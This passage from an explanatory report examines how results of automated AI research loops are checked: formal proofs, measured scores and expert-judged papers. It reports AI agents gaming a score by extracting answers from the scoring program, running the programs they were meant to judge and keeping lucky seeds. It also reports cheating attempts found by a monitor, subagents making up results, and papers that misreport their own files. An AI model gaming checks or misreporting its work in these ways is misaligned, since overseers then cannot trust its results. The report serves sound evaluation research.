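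As a precaution, the new researcher can write down rival explanations, and a test for each, before reading the loop's results. Liu, Pei and colleagues' packages make this easier because they store experiment plans separately from results. A researcher given only H65's question, whether scGPT had learned blood development, might well have started by testing an untrained model.

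## What complete systems have produced

The amount of work left for people depends on how a loop's final result is checked. Some systems have produced proofs that a computer can verify, some have found methods whose performance can be measured, and others have written papers that only experts can judge.

| Final check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the statement they meant, and who deserves credit |
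| Score on test data | The method did well on that data | Whether the system gamed the score, and whether the method works elsewhere |
| Expert opinion | These experts found the work convincing | Whether they missed an error, and whether other experts would agree |

### Formal proofs

A proof checker is a program that verifies a mathematical proof step by step. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an agent writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. An agent then writes a proof in the same language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If a step fails, the agent can see which one and try again.

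Lean's proof checker makes an unusually good gate. If a loop tests 10,000 false hypotheses at a threshold of 0.001, about ten will pass by luck, but Lean will reject every faulty proof, however many the loop submits, unless Lean itself has a bug. A proof that passes after thousands of failures is as valid as one that passes the first time, so readers don't need to know how many attempts there were.

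Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal theorem states only that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that theorem. A correct theorem also requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

In September 2026, an OpenAI system resolved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

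The system ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, so some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. About 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without internal friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Staff also used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

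A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI describes using Lean only after the search had succeeded. People chose the problems, moved the computing power and decided when to share ideas.

The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one resolves it. The agents proved the two that allow an outside force, so their proof does not show whether a fluid can break down in this way without one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to confirm that a statement in Lean is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

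Checking a proof in Lean also can't establish who deserves the credit. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced results on closely related problems, which he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained with help from several AI models. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

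OpenAI had started its effort after hearing rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. It recognises their priority on one of the related problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists raised the same two issues. The theory describes forces between subatomic particles, and proving that it exists is half of another Millennium Prize problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a committee of five experts who reviewed the proof. A computer could determine whether the proof was valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

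The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's system had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. This took expert work that no proof checker could do. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In their statement of 25 November, they added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on.

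First Proof, a benchmark from October 2026, gave AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help. The problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions for correctness and, separately, for adequate citation. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems correctly for $36, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888, and seven of its solutions had adequate citations.

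Most scientific claims can't be checked with this kind of gate. A claim like "scGPT has learned how blood develops" doesn't follow from axioms, so it needs evidence from data.

### Measured scores

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well using only labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

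The score, called the "performance gap recovered", is similar to Garg's measure of the share of possible improvement achieved. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the model does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents had an advantage because they could invent new methods and spent about 800 hours in total, but the gap is large.

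The agents worked separately but could read each other's findings and code. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a fixed sequence of steps made the agents do worse, because it forced them to run full experiments before they had checked the assumption behind an idea with a small test.

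The agents had no access to the correct answers but could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In the maths task, the most common answer to a question was usually right. One agent told the strong model to choose it and ignored the teacher.
- In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
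- Agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring program. They changed the answer to one question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

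Unlimited scoring also makes the 0.97 weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become validation data. H38's external panel lost its value in the same way in the scGPT search. Wen and colleagues had included test questions from different sources to catch methods that only suited the training data, but in maths and coding some of the shortcuts worked on those questions too.

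The team therefore tried two of the best methods on tasks the agents had not developed them for, adjusting only the settings. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. So the top method worked on more than one dataset, although it lost half of its benefit on coding.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a half-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported whether the best method works at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model and that a better version might succeed.

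In a broader test in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents look for training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and privacy violations. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance it closed on public benchmarks. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before the method was run and enforced the rules, including a ban on copying Claude's own behaviour into the other model.

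The agents improved the scores for all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence than a high score on the benchmarks used in the search, because the agents could not tune their methods to the unseen benchmarks.

The comparison with people is less clear. On deception, the agents closed on average 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one human idea was strong despite the low average. The agents could also test and revise their methods more than 150 times, while the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it.

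Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. It could have missed some, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most, because the agents' attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in their written reasoning.

This time the methods also improved a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. The score still reflects only benchmark performance. The team did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and it checked only a limited set of other abilities for damage.

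### Open-ended papers

No program can reliably score an open-ended paper, so people have to judge it. Conference review is a weak test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones, though the AI Scientist's developers did disclose their two unsuccessful submissions.

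Kirgis and colleagues ran a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it was built for.

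An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for GPUs. It could start other agents, search the web and send drafts to several AI reviewers. For each question, an author from the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The persona paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

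The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too easily, often after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of tabular data, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It concluded that signals inside the model could not reveal a change in the data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

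To prevent hasty decisions, Kirgis and colleagues used a gate that barred an agent from writing for the first 48 hours unless another agent judged that it had explored enough. The persona agent still settled on a method after five hours. A time limit enforced by a program would have prevented early writing, but not necessarily early commitment to an idea.

The AI reviewer performed better than the executor. It accepted no draft in about 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, much as ARIS's instructions encourage, instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewer also listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

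Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusion more attractive. Subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

To test whether the software around the model was to blame, the team repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found real data that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The paper again made no new contribution.

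Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The detailed complaints about the data and reasoning are harder to dismiss than the scores, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints. Both companies have released stronger models since the paper came out in August 2026.

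### Papers, files and human inspection

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) examined many more papers in less depth. It reported on ResearchArena, in which three coding agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics, at about $9 per paper. Every paper went through three kinds of review. An automated reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscript. The three coding agents then reviewed each paper with access to its code and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper, its files and the earlier reviews.

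| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone, out of 10 | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

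Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored as well as human ones. The same reviewer gave human submissions to ICLR an average of 5.42, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. But this reviewer barely distinguished good papers from bad. It gave accepted human papers 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02. The human reviewers' wider gap is partly inevitable, because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept.

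Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the files. The second review also used different models and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The human inspection gives a clearer reason to distrust the manuscripts, since nearly a third of Claude Code's papers reported results or methods that did not match the files. Some of the false references may be less serious, because that category includes real papers cited with wrong bibliographic details.

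Codex rarely misreported anything, but many of its papers were pilot studies too small to support a useful conclusion. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. When they reran Codex's GPU topics on much faster hardware, its average score with access to the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

Newer models probably invent fewer results. In the five runs from October 2026 described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the reported numbers in every draft that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote. Claude's most important objections were about interpretation, which the agents in the shadow evaluation also struggled with.

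### Loops with an outside check

Even a good final check comes too late to steer the search, so in an August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues classified each loop by what decides its next step. They counted a loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determined how the loop revised its next hypothesis. They called a loop mechanical if the system's own score determined the revision.

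Nine of the 24 systems examined fed their results back into the next step. Seven of these loops were mechanical, including both versions of The AI Scientist. For another, the developers claimed a closed loop, but the released material did not show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020, met the standard for external validation. It used physical measurements to choose its next experiment and did not use a language model.

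The rule excludes some systems that test their ideas in the real world. ChatBattery, for example, had a battery material made in a laboratory, but only to confirm its final candidate. The rule would probably also exclude the Navier–Stokes agents, because Lean verified their proof only after they had found it. The scGPT search would count as mechanical, since its gates were scores calculated from existing data.

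The count covers work up to June 2026 and is not a complete history. Ding and colleagues discuss the yeast robot Adam as a predecessor but leave it out of the nine. The classifications are also rough. A second person, who had read only the abstracts, independently classified ten of the systems and matched the original autonomy level for only half of them.

The same survey found that 20 of the 24 systems had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or step-by-step records of their runs. Outsiders therefore lack the records needed to reproduce a particular result from the other 15.
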